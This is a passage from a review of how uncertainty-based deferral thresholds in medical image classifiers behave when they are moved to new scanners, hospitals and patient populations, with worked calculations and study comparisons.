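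Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on real photographs from Chákṣu, a dataset taken with a camera that AIROGS doesn't include. AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.61, close to guessing. At the usual decision threshold of 0.5, the ensemble found 4% of the glaucoma cases, while SWAG found 71% but called most healthy eyes diseased. They didn't test deferral on Chákṣu because the predictions were so poor. Their evidence that uncertainty scores hold up better therefore comes entirely from artificially degraded photographs similar to those the models were trained on.

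They acknowledge that they tested only two learned rules on a single dataset. Another limit is that neither rule was trained on an expert's answers. In the two-stage loss, a constant replaces the term that records whether the expert was right, and the one-stage loss also uses a fixed cost. The comparison is therefore between two ways of recognising the model's likely errors. It does not show whether a rule trained to recognise a particular doctor's strengths would do better than an uncertainty threshold, or how well such a rule would work with other doctors and another camera.

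## How a fixed threshold fails when the data change

A fixed threshold can fail in two ways. The uncertainty scores may all rise or fall, so the expert receives more or fewer cases than planned. The link between score and error may also weaken, so the model makes more errors on the cases it answers, even if the expert's workload stays the same. A new camera or a new group of patients can cause either failure or both.

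### Deferral rate and selective risk on target data

Keep the threshold τ from the source data, and write F_T(τ) for the share of target cases whose uncertainty is at or below it. Then rank the target cases from the least uncertain (q = 0) to the most uncertain (q = 1), and write e_T(q) for the model's error rate at rank q. On the target data,

$$c = F_T(\tau), \qquad \text{deferral rate} = 1 - F_T(\tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{c}\int_0^{c} e_T(q)\,dq,$$

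where c is the coverage. If the scores move but the ranking stays the same, only F_T(τ) changes. If the link between score and error weakens, e_T(q) changes. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) defines the same quantities as averages over the target inputs. It also treats the selective risk as infinite when the model answers nothing, so a rule can't succeed by deferring everyone.

Suppose the logarithms of the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold defers 20% of source cases. The threshold then lies 0.84 above the mean logarithm. A new scanner that doubles every score keeps the ranking of the cases but adds log 2, or 0.69, to every logarithm. The threshold is then only 0.15 above the new mean, and the expert receives 44% of cases. A scanner that halves every score also keeps the ranking, but the threshold is then 1.53 above the mean and the expert receives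 only 6% of cases.

Rescaling the scores changes the deferral rate more when the scores cluster more tightly. With a standard deviation of 0.5, doubling the scores would raise the deferral rate from 20% to 71%, and halving them would lower it to about 1%.

Suppose the model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. Ten are among the 560 cases with the lowest scores, 18 among the next 240, 28 among the next 140, and 24 among the 60 with the highest scores. On the source data, the model answers the 800 cases with the lowest scores and makes 28 errors, a selective risk of 3.5%. Now suppose the model also makes 60 more errors on the target images, all among the 560 cases with the lowest scores. The table shows the deferral rate and the selective risk with the frozen threshold.

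| | Scores keep their scale | Scores move |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors still have high scores** | 20% deferred, 3.5% risk, as planned | Doubled: 44% deferred, 1.8% risk. Halved: 6% deferred, 6.0% risk |
| **Many errors have low scores** | 20% deferred, 11.0% risk | Doubled: 44% deferred, 12.5% risk. Halved: 6% deferred, 12.3% risk |

In the top row, a new threshold that defers 20% of target cases brings the risk back to 3.5%. In the bottom row, resetting the threshold the same way restores the workload but leaves the risk at 11%. A stricter threshold raises the risk slightly, because the model would have answered most of the additional deferred cases correctly.

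Halving every score raises selective risk without changing the ranking, so a rise in risk doesn't prove that the ranking has failed. Even a perfect ranking can't keep the risk down if the model gets so much worse that it makes errors at every rank. This happened in the corruption test by Mucsányi and colleagues, where more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, although the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones.

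A hospital can detect a change in the deferral rate within days, because counting deferrals needs no diagnoses. Measuring the selective risk requires knowing which accepted answers were wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly states that, if the shift could be of any kind, unlabelled images can show that the inputs have changed but cannot establish where the conformal threshold for each class should be. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes more generally from earlier theory that any guarantee under an arbitrary shift needs either assumptions about how source and target are related or a model that may decline to answer.

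### A mammography scanner that moved the scores

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, show how much a change of scanner can shift a model's output. They trained a network to detect breast cancer and set its decision threshold on British mammograms from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. When they applied the network to mammograms from three other makes of machine, AUROC was maintained on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

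The change was worst on an IMS Giotto machine, where Youden's index was only 0.295. Roschewitz and colleagues then adjusted the scores until their distribution matched that of the Hologic machines, and the index rose to 0.651. The adjustment keeps the images in the same order, so the model could still tell cancer from healthy tissue, and the threshold had failed because the scores moved. However, the Giotto images came from Hungary, so differences between the patients may have contributed.

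On the other two machines, Youden's index was almost the same before and after the adjustment (0.599 and 0.594 on one, 0.644 and 0.640 on the other), although the balance between missed cancers and false alarms had changed there too. The index weighs sensitivity and specificity equally, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. All of these tests used decision thresholds, so they don't show how much the same machines would shift an uncertainty score.

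### Prevalence and case mix

A new patient population can change the share of cases a fixed threshold defers, even if each image gets the same score it would have had at the old hospital. Suppose a rule defers 40% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. It defers 22% of all patients if 40% have the disease, but only 11.5% if 5% have it. The expert's workload nearly halves because there are fewer diseased patients, who tend to have high scores.

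Prevalence also changes how far anyone can trust the accepted answers. Write π for the share of accepted cases that are diseased. If the model calls 90% of the diseased accepted cases positive and 10% of the healthy ones, the chance that a positive call is right is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

At a prevalence of 40%, the share of positive calls that are correct is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. At 5%, it is 0.045/0.14, or 32%, so about two out of three positive calls are false alarms. The denominator is the share of accepted cases that the model calls positive, which is the sum of true and false positives. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?*, a decision model from 2008, calculates the recall rate of a screening programme from the same two parts.

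The selective risk does not show this change. The model is wrong on 10% of the diseased cases and 10% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is 10% at any prevalence. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence either. Meanwhile, the share of negative calls that are right rises from 93% to 99%. A hospital that moves a threshold from a specialist clinic to a screening programme should therefore check positive and negative calls separately.

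Other changes in the mix of patients do affect the selective risk. Suppose the model errs on 2% of accepted cases from younger patients and 12% of those from older patients. If older patients make up 10% of accepted cases in the source data, the selective risk there is 3%. At a hospital where they make up 60%, it is 8%, although the model is no worse for either group. The guarantees described earlier don't protect against this. As *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains, they hold only on average over the distribution of the calibration data.

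### When the members agree on a wrong answer

Mutual information can't detect an error that all the members share, as with the earlier image on which they all agreed. New equipment can cause such errors, because members trained on the same data tend to learn the same cues. If a new camera makes the edge of every photograph dark, and all the members have learned to associate dark patches with haemorrhages, they will agree that healthy eyes are diseased.

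*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a mechanical reason why this can happen far from the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues beyond the last training example. In one test, an ensemble predicted a quantity that falls with the square of the distance, at distances outside the training range. Its members all continued in the same direction, so they were badly wrong but hardly disagreed.

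In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that an ensemble's disagreement need not match the mutual information it is meant to estimate. In the simplest example, all the training cases come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label depends on a hidden bit that the training data contain no information about. For someone who knew how the data arose, the mutual information for a case in the second region would be log 2, the maximum for two classes. More data from the first region would not reduce it, but a single label from the second would bring it to zero.

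The disagreement among an actual ensemble's members depends on how its developers trained it. If training leads every member to the same function, the disagreement falls to zero even though the true uncertainty is unchanged. An ordinary deep ensemble is closer to the case where the members fit the training data exactly but are still influenced by their random starting weights. Young shows that the disagreement then depends on the size of those starting weights, which the developer chooses. The disagreement can be much too high or much too low. These results concern idealised models, so they prove that disagreement can mislead but don't show how often it does so on medical images.

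Experiments show that the members of an ensemble can make very similar predictions even when they are trained separately. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found this in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, which tested networks for data such as molecules and road maps, where each item is linked to its neighbours. In classification, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. Ensembles of ten did no better, and the advantage was as small or smaller on shifted data. Vieira and colleagues link the problem to the way these networks average over neighbours, so it may well be milder for images.

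Image classifiers can have this problem too. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) tested ensembles in which each member was itself an average of several networks. As the number of networks per member grew, mutual information shrank, even far from the training data, and became worse at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. This happens because mutual information depends on differences between members, which averaging reduces.

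Deferring images that look unlike the training data as well only partly fixes the problem, because unusual inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong, as on ImageNet. For this reason, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for decisions by language models, leaves distance from the training data out of its risk estimate. Some new kinds of question were far from the familiar data but easy, while others resembled it and received confident wrong answers.

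### An error budget for selective classification

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of one that defers its errors first. If a model is right on a share a of all cases, the best possible accuracy on the accepted cases at coverage c is

$$\text{best accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The model in the ten invented cases is right on seven, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 70% of cases without an error. It actually gets six of those seven right, because case 5 is a confident error. The difference of 14 percentage points is what Rabanser and Papernot call the selective-classification gap. They show that it is no larger than the sum of several terms:

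$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term covers cases that are ambiguous even to the best possible model, such as a speck that could be dust or a haemorrhage. The approximation term measures how far the actual model is from that best one. The ranking term measures the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. The statistical term accounts for the limited number of test cases, and the last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

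Rabanser and Papernot's upper bound on the shift part of the gap is the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function that the type of model can express. Because this is a worst case, it can't be used to predict how much of the gap a particular camera will cause. It does mean that a small gap on source data is little evidence of a small gap at a hospital whose images differ a lot.

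They tested the effect of shift in three settings. They slanted, rotated or moved the test points in an artificial dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. They added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to CIFAR-10 images at increasing strength. The third setting was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, where the test slides came from a different hospital. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below the best possible curve. They interpret this as models becoming confidently wrong.

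### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar decline on satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image networks, keeping the networks' weights fixed. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets, at five levels of severity. They used the highest class probability as the confidence score, rather than mutual information.

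The gain from deferring the least confident 10% of images shrank to about zero as the corruption grew stronger. For a few networks, the gain became slightly negative, meaning they classified the deferred images correctly more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline occurs because deferring a tenth of the images cannot help much when most answers are wrong, however good the ranking is. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under level 3 cloud and 15% under level 5. By the formula for the best possible accuracy, deferring a tenth of the images can add at most 9 percentage points to an accuracy of 84%, 4 points to 34% and less than 2 points to 15%.

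The study also averages the gap over all coverage levels, which lets us separate the two effects. This average was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under level 3 cloud and 0.201 under level 5. Ranking the images at random would give an average gap of −a log a, where a is the accuracy, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 in these three cases. So the confidence ranking was roughly a quarter of the way from perfect to random on clean images, half at level 3 and 70% at level 5. These figures are approximate because they use averages over networks and datasets, but the ranking clearly got worse too.

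The researchers trained an ensemble of five classifiers from different random starts on top of each fixed network. This reduced the overconfidence somewhat at level 3 but left most of it. For one network, the ensemble was worse calibrated than the single classifier at level 5. This is to be expected when all the members receive the same features. A Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

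When the images were degraded, the internal features of networks pretrained on satellite images changed less than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the satellite networks' confidence hardly fell. About 14% of their test images combined a larger than usual change in the features with a confident wrong answer, compared with 6% for the networks pretrained on photographs. The researchers treat the stable features as a possible cause of the overconfidence, not an established one, partly because one network had similarly stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

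Heavy cloud is an extreme comparison, because few hospitals would keep using a model whose accuracy had dropped to 34%. The strongest motion blur was milder, leaving an average accuracy of 47% and a gap of 0.148, about 40% of the way to a random ranking. The corruptions were also synthetic, but ranking by uncertainty has failed on real retinal photographs too.

### What a referral curve leaves untested

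A referral curve for a new hospital uses cutoffs that are all set from that hospital's own cases, as in the test by Band and colleagues. This sets the coverage c directly, without using F_T(τ), so the curve depends only on e_T(q), the errors at each rank.

The three scanners in the worked example therefore have identical referral curves when the error pattern stays the same. On each curve, the selective risk is 3.5% when 20% of cases are deferred. But clinics using the frozen threshold would defer 20%, 44% and 6% of their cases, and the curves don't show this difference.

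Rabanser and Papernot define their cutoffs in this way, so doubling every score would leave their gap unchanged. They list a small term for the noise in choosing a threshold from m validation cases, which makes coverage miss its target c by about √(c(1−c)/m). For a target of 80% and 1,000 cases, that is 1.3 percentage points, whereas the scanner that doubled every score moved coverage by 24 points. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) plots results for thresholds computed on a validation set and on the test set itself. The satellite study used only the test set, since its 10% is a tenth of whatever images are being tested.

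If the referral curve at the new hospital is flat, a frozen threshold can't help, because every threshold corresponds to some point on that curve and no point is better than answering every case. A good curve shows only that some threshold would work there. To find out whether the old one does, researchers have to apply it unchanged and report both the deferral rate and the selective risk. On the scanner that doubled every score, a selective risk of 1.8% would look like an improvement on 3.5% to anyone who didn't know that the experts were reading more than twice as many cases.

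## Experiments that carried a fixed threshold to new hospitals and equipment

In pathology studies that deferred uncertain cases, researchers often chose the threshold by hand after seeing the uncertainty scores of their test cases. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues criticised this practice in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022). They set their thresholds on training data alone and applied them unchanged to slides from other institutions. Later studies have run similar tests on CT scans, ultrasound and MRI, with less encouraging results.

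### What the thresholds added on lung cancer slides

Dolezal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two common kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on slides of stained tissue. The source data were 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. The target data were 1,306 slides from 416 patients in CPTAC, another public collection with slides from several institutions, and 190 slides from 186 patients at the Mayo Clinic.

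A whole slide is too large for the network, so the researchers cut each one into tiles, typically one or two thousand. The network processed each tile 30 times with dropout, and the standard deviation of the 30 predictions was the tile's uncertainty. The researchers removed tiles whose uncertainty was above a first threshold. They averaged the remaining tiles' predictions and uncertainties to get the slide's prediction and uncertainty, then applied a second threshold to the slide's uncertainty. They chose both thresholds to maximise Youden's index on each of five inner splits of the training data, then kept the lowest tile threshold and the highest slide threshold, which made the rule strict about tiles and lenient about slides.

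Accuracy on the accepted patients was 97.5% in CPTAC and 100% at the Mayo Clinic. Without uncertainty scores, a separately trained network that used every tile and made a prediction for every patient was 85.3% and 94.1% accurate. Deferral explains only part of the difference, because the two networks also differed in their training and in the tiles they used. Measuring the effect of deferral would require comparing the same network's accuracy on all patients and on the accepted ones.

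The deferral rate is also uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues trained models on different numbers of slides and report acceptance as a range across all of them. The models accepted 66–100% of patients in CPTAC and 70.9–94.6% at the Mayo Clinic, compared with an average of about 82% of slides in the source data. The model behind the 97.5% could therefore have deferred anywhere from none to 34% of the CPTAC patients, so we can't tell whether the new slides changed the experts' workload.

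The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic covers between 132 and 176 patients. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 2%. The model also separated the two cancers well among the patients it deferred there, with an AUROC of 0.94, so many of those deferrals were probably unnecessary. In CPTAC, no model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on deferred patients.

Deferral didn't help when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the source data. The largest of these tests had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer for training and setting the thresholds, so the cause may be the imbalance or the shortage of slides. Either would be a problem in screening, where disease is rare.

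### Tumours with no correct answer

Dolezal and colleagues also tested the lung model on slides of tumours from other organs. Some were adenocarcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas, which the model could still classify correctly. The rule deferred 41% of the adenocarcinoma slides, and accuracy rose from 76.3% without uncertainty scores to 95.2% on the slides it accepted. For squamous cell carcinomas, accuracy was already 98.6% without uncertainty scores, and it rose to 99.8% after the rule deferred 34% of the slides.

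Another 4,015 slides showed tumours that were neither squamous cell carcinoma nor adenocarcinoma, the model's only two possible answers. The rule deferred 78.5% of these slides and accepted the model's wrong answer on the other 21.5% (412 labelled squamous cell carcinoma and 450 labelled adenocarcinoma).

The rule did much better on artificial slides that an image generator had made to look halfway between the two cancers. It accepted fewer than 1% of them, even though they made up as much as half of the data in some tests. The score evidently reflects uncertainty between the two cancers, but it is less reliable for a third type of tumour, which can still look much more like one of the two than the other.

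A few such slides can noticeably raise the error rate. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 slides, of which 950 show one of the two lung cancers. The model accepts three quarters of these and is wrong on 2.5% of those it accepts, or about 18 slides. Accepting 21.5% of the other 50 slides adds about 11 errors and raises the selective risk from 2.5% to 4%.

### More deferrals at the same accuracy

In *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026) report both the deferral rate and the selective risk for a fixed threshold. Their system, Hetairos, is a non-Bayesian model that assigns slides of brain and spinal tumours to one of 102 subtypes, which pathologists otherwise distinguish with a molecular test. Its confidence is the probability it gives its top answer, and answers above 0.5 count as high-confidence.

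On 1,102 slides from Heidelberg, where the developers had trained it, the system accepted 70% of cases and was right on 88% of them. With the same threshold, it accepted 55% of 1,796 slides from nine other groups of patients and was right on 87%. Accuracy on the low-confidence cases was also about the same, at 46% and 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 68%, almost entirely because a larger share of cases were low-confidence. The threshold therefore kept accuracy on accepted cases nearly constant at the new hospitals by deferring 45% of cases instead of 30%.

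A threshold on the top probability should keep working at new sites if the probabilities stay calibrated. Jin and colleagues found that Hetairos's accuracy at the new sites matched or exceeded its stated confidence. One reason may be that Hetairos builds on a network that other researchers had pretrained on a very large collection of slides. The evaluation was also somewhat easier than routine practice, because the main results cover tumours for which the molecular test gave a clear answer.

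Another 3,110 slides, from a public brain tumour collection, had pathologists' diagnoses but no molecular results. The system accepted half of them, with an accuracy of 85.6%. It was also tested on 210 new cases at Heidelberg between August 2024 and June 2025, without pathologists seeing its answers. It accepted 133 of these (63%), and 120 of the accepted answers (90%) agreed with the final diagnosis.

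Deferred cases in this application need the molecular test, because a pathologist with only the slide would often do worse than Hetairos. Five neuropathologists who classified 210 slides by eye were right 30% of the time on average, compared with 68% for Hetairos, and they were less accurate than the model even on slides where its confidence was low.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*. They trained networks to outline the infection on MRI scans from one Chinese hospital and tested them on 50 patients from two others. The deferral threshold was an average predictive entropy of 0.52 across a patient's scan, the median of five thresholds chosen with Youden's index at the first hospital. They counted an outline as unreliable if its Dice score was below 0.80. On the new patients, the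 threshold flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 94.5%), and 89.5% of the outlines it accepted were reliable.

These rates imply that the threshold deferred about 44% of the new patients. Duan and colleagues give no deferral rate for the first hospital, so it's unclear whether the workload changed. No whole number of patients out of 50 or fewer gives exactly 84.3%, so that figure may be an average over several models. The researchers rescaled the entropies of the 50 new patients to run from 0 to 1. If they used those patients' highest and lowest values, the threshold was partly reset using the new data. They warn against using 0.52 on another manufacturer's scanners without recalibrating it.

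### How much extra work comes from the case mix

Deferrals may rise because the patients are different or because the images of similar patients are different. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024) give enough detail in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* to partly separate these two causes. They studied a model that estimates the risk that a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is cancerous. The model combines 20 networks trained on data from an American screening trial.

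In one study, researchers set deferral thresholds on 883 nodules from a Danish screening trial, 65 of them malignant, and applied them to 374 nodules from a Dutch hospital, 207 of them malignant. The Danish scans were all low-dose screening scans, while the Dutch scans came from routine care, with varied settings and sometimes a contrast agent. Under the capacity rule, the thresholds were the 90th and 95th percentiles of the Danish uncertainty scores, which deferred 10% and 5% of the Danish nodules. The same thresholds deferred 27% and 15% of the Dutch nodules.

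The score was the average entropy of the 20 networks' individual predictions. It doesn't directly measure disagreement between the networks, although Peeters and colleagues describe it as capturing the variability of the ensemble. If ten networks gave a risk of 1% and ten gave 99%, the score would be 0.08 bits, far below the 90th-percentile threshold of 0.51, and the rule would not defer the nodule. When the networks agree, the rule defers nodules with a risk between about 11% and 89%, so in practice it is close to a threshold on the probability.

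The change in case mix seems at first to explain the extra deferrals at the 90th-percentile threshold. On the Danish data, the rule deferred 8% of benign nodules and 38% of malignant ones. At those rates, a hospital where 55% of nodules are malignant would defer 25% of all nodules, close to the 27% observed.

But the rates themselves changed. The rule deferred 32% of the benign Dutch nodules and only 23% of the malignant ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The Dutch cancers were about twice as large on average, which probably made them easier to recognise. The benign nodules were larger too, but size doesn't account for much of their increase:

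| Benign nodules | Deferred in the Danish trial | Deferred at the Dutch hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | 9 of 462 (2%) | 8 of 69 (12%) |
| 6 to 8 mm | 9 of 169 (5%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| 8 mm or more | 46 of 187 (25%) | 32 of 69 (46%) |

If the rule had deferred benign Dutch nodules in each size group at the Danish rate, it would have deferred 12% of them, but it actually deferred 32%. Most of the increase must therefore come from something other than the mix of size groups, such as the scanner settings, the contrast agent or other differences between the patients. This comparison is rough because some size groups contain few nodules and the last has no upper limit.

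The extra deferrals brought little benefit. AUROC on the Dutch data was 0.88 for all nodules and 0.90 for those accepted at the 90th-percentile threshold, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With the decision threshold set so that the model cleared 95% of benign nodules, it found 32% of the cancers among all the Dutch nodules and 34% among the accepted ones. In the Danish trial, it found 68% of the cancers among all nodules and just over 80% among the accepted ones.

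Peeters and colleagues emphasized the deferred nodules more, for which AUROC was only 0.62 in both datasets. Some of this is due to the method, because the rule defers nodules with middling probabilities, and cases within a band are harder for any model to rank than cases across the full range. The study doesn't report an error rate at a frozen decision threshold, so it shows how the workload changed but not the selective risk.

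### Thresholds that vary before any change of hospital

The 2026 thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues is the only one here that used mutual information. They first tested their five-network ensemble within the source dataset, TN5000, which has 5,000 ultrasound images. In each of five rounds, they held back 1,000 images for testing and split the other 4,000 into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for recalibrating the probabilities, and 400 for setting the thresholds. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so images of the same patient may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the results look too good.

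Their rule has a deferral threshold on mutual information and two thresholds on the probability of cancer. In the main internal test, the deferral threshold let through 80% of the images used to set the thresholds. The lower probability threshold was the highest value at which at least 98% of "no biopsy" recommendations were right. The upper probability threshold was the lowest value at which at least 95% of biopsy recommendations were right.

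The thresholds varied from round to round, although all the images came from the same dataset. The mutual information threshold ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111, the lower probability threshold from 0.01 to 0.38, and the upper probability threshold from 0.55 to 0.92. The share of test images sent to the radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%, so a hospital's workload could change a lot just because the developers had drawn a different 400 images.

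The lower threshold is unstable because so few images determine it. At the average rate in the tests, about 35 of 400 images would get a "no biopsy" suggestion. If fewer than 50 images get that suggestion, a single cancer among them is enough to miss the 98% target, so the threshold can depend on the model's output for one unusual cancer.

Sadib and colleagues also compared three uncertainty scores by averaging the error rate on accepted images over all levels of coverage. The average was 4.5% for mutual information, 3.6% for variance across the networks and 3.1% for one minus the top probability. Since the model was wrong on about 11% of all images, a random ranking would give 11% and a perfect one about 0.7%. Under the complete rule, 30% to 32% of images went to the radiologist, whichever score was used. The share of cancers given a "no biopsy" suggestion was 0.39% with mutual information,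 0.22% with variance and 0.14% with the top probability.

Mutual information remained the main score because the study was designed to test disagreement between networks. Using five networks instead of one also made only a modest difference. With the top probability as the score, single networks sent an average of 33.3% of images to the radiologist, compared with 32.3% for the ensemble. Single networks suggested no biopsy for 0.26% of cancers, compared with 0.14% for the ensemble.

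### From TN5000 to TN3K

For the external test, Sadib and colleagues trained a new ensemble on TN5000 and fixed its weights, calibration and thresholds. They applied it to 614 images from another thyroid dataset, TN3K. AUROC fell from 0.94 on TN5000 to 0.79 on TN3K, and calibration error rose from about 1% to 19%.

The strict policy for this test set a limit on mutual information that was meant to let through 50% of images. It let through 126 of the 614, or 20.5%. Of those 126, 26 had intermediate probabilities and also went to the radiologist, who therefore received 83.7% of all the images. The model recommended a biopsy for 94 nodules, of which 72 were malignant, a precision of 76.6% against the target of 95%. It suggested skipping a biopsy for only six nodules. All six were benign, but that is too few to show that such suggestions are safe.

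The 80% policy, added to match the internal tests, sent 63.0% of images to the radiologist, about twice the share on TN5000. Its biopsy recommendations were even less precise, at 62.4%.

Part of this change comes from the lower prevalence of cancer in TN3K. Sadib and colleagues studied the effect of prevalence by keeping the results for benign and malignant images fixed and changing only their proportions. As assumed prevalence fell from 70% to 5%, the precision of biopsy recommendations fell from 94.8% to 29.3%. The same calculation with the TN3K proportions shows what the 80% policy would have done there if only the prevalence had changed:

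| | TN5000 | Expected on TN3K from prevalence alone | Observed on TN3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 18.7% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| Sent to the radiologist | 31.1% | 44.3% | 63.0% |
| Precision of biopsy recommendations | 95.1% | 82.8% | 62.4% |

The radiologist's share rose by 32 percentage points. Prevalence accounts for about 13 of those points and for somewhat more than a third of the loss of precision. The comparison is approximate because the external test used a newly trained ensemble. The model should have cleared about 115 nodules without a biopsy, but it cleared six and sent most of the others to the radiologist.

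The 80% policy's threshold also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model was wrong on 204 of the 614 images. The policy accepted 227 images, and the model was wrong on 83 of them, a selective risk of 37%, compared with 5% on TN5000. Among the 387 images deferred to the radiologist, the model would have been wrong on 31%. This difference could be due to chance, but the accepted images were no safer than the deferred ones. The strict policy did better, with 22% wrong among the 100 accepted images and 35% among the rest.

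Loosening the limit on mutual information didn't always reduce the radiologist's workload. The 90% and 95% policies both sent about 74% of images for review, more than the 80% policy, and had a precision of about 77%. This is probably because each policy had its own probability thresholds. A looser limit lets through more doubtful images, so the upper threshold may have to rise to keep 95% of the recommendations right on the source data. Changing one threshold at a new hospital can therefore have the opposite of the intended effect if the others change with it.

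### The results side by side

| Study | Score | Deferred on source data | Deferred on target data | Performance on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues, CPTAC | standard deviation with dropout | about 18% on average | 0–34% | 97.5% accuracy |
| Dolezal and colleagues, Mayo Clinic | standard deviation with dropout | about 18% on average | 5–29% | 100% accuracy |
| Peeters and colleagues, 90th percentile | average member entropy | 10% | 27% | AUROC 0.93 on source, 0.90 on target |
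| Peeters and colleagues, 95th percentile | average member entropy | 5% | 15% | AUROC 0.94 on source, 0.89 on target |
| Sadib and colleagues, 50% policy | mutual information, then probability | 50% intended, before the probability check | 79.5% before the probability check, 83.7% after | biopsy precision 76.6%, target 95% |
| Sadib and colleagues, 80% policy | mutual information, then probability | 31.1% | 63.0% | biopsy precision 95.1% on source, 62.4% on target |
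| Jin and colleagues | top probability | 30% | 45% | accuracy 88% on source, 87% on target |
| Duan and colleagues | predictive entropy with dropout | not reported | about 44% | 89.5% of outlines reliable on target |

In every study that reports one deferral rate per dataset, the model's rate was 1.5 to 3 times as high on the target data as on the source data. In each of these tests, a hospital that planned its staffing from the developer's figures would have had too few readers for the deferred cases.

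The accuracy of the accepted answers varied much more. It held up for brain tumours, where the model's overall accuracy had fallen by seven percentage points, but fell sharply for thyroid nodules, where overall accuracy had fallen from 89% to 67%. A frozen threshold may therefore work about as well as the model it is applied to, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

The experiments also don't show which score transfers best. Mutual information did badly, but it was tested on the model whose performance fell most. Sadib and colleagues applied only the mutual information policies to TN3K, so we don't know whether variance or the top probability would have done better on the same images.

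### Changing the machine alone

In all of these studies, the move to a new hospital or collection changed the equipment, the patients and often the preparation of the images at the same time. In the thyroid study, the researchers cropped the TN5000 images around rectangles that annotators had drawn, but cropped the TN3K images around detailed outlines of the nodules. The cropping could therefore have caused some of the failure, and Sadib and colleagues say they couldn't isolate its effect. Dolezal and colleagues digitally adjusted the colours of all their slides towards a common standard, which may have removed some of the differences between laboratories before they applied the threshold.

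One early way to handle differences between machines in medical AI was to separate reading the image from making the diagnosis. *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, an editorial in *EBioMedicine*, describes a 2018 system by Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Google's DeepMind for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the layers of the retina. One network marks signs of disease on the scan. A second uses these markings to recommend how urgently the patient needs care, with a confidence for its recommendation. In principle, a new scanner should mainly affect the first network. If that network still marks the scan correctly, the second network's confidence should mean the same as before.

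*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) uses a method whose guarantee may no longer hold with a new slide scanner, even if the tissue is the same. Later, larger studies, such as Jin and colleagues', cover many more hospitals but don't separate the scanner's effect from that of other differences. The mammography software upgrade described in the first section is closer to a change of equipment alone, but it concerned a decision threshold.

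A laboratory can isolate the effect of a scanner by scanning the same tissue slides on two machines. Suppose a model with a fixed threshold defers 40 of 200 slides on the old scanner and 70 on the new one, with 30 slides deferred on both. The patients and diagnoses are the same, so neither can explain the increase from 20% to 35%.

Of the 50 slides whose status changes, 40 are deferred only on the new scanner and 10 only on the old one. If the scanner made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. Scanning some slides twice on the old machine would show how many change status even when the scanner stays the same.

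The laboratory needs only one set of diagnoses to compare the selective risk on the two scanners. If the model makes 8 errors among the 160 slides it accepts on the old scanner and 6 among the 130 it accepts on the new one, the risk is about 5% on both. Switching to the new scanner would then have added 30 expert reviews without making the accepted answers noticeably more accurate. The same design is harder to use with CT, because a second scan exposes the patient to more radiation, but it would suit OCT and ultrasound, which use no ionizing radiation.

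## Retinal screening, where the ranking by uncertainty broke down

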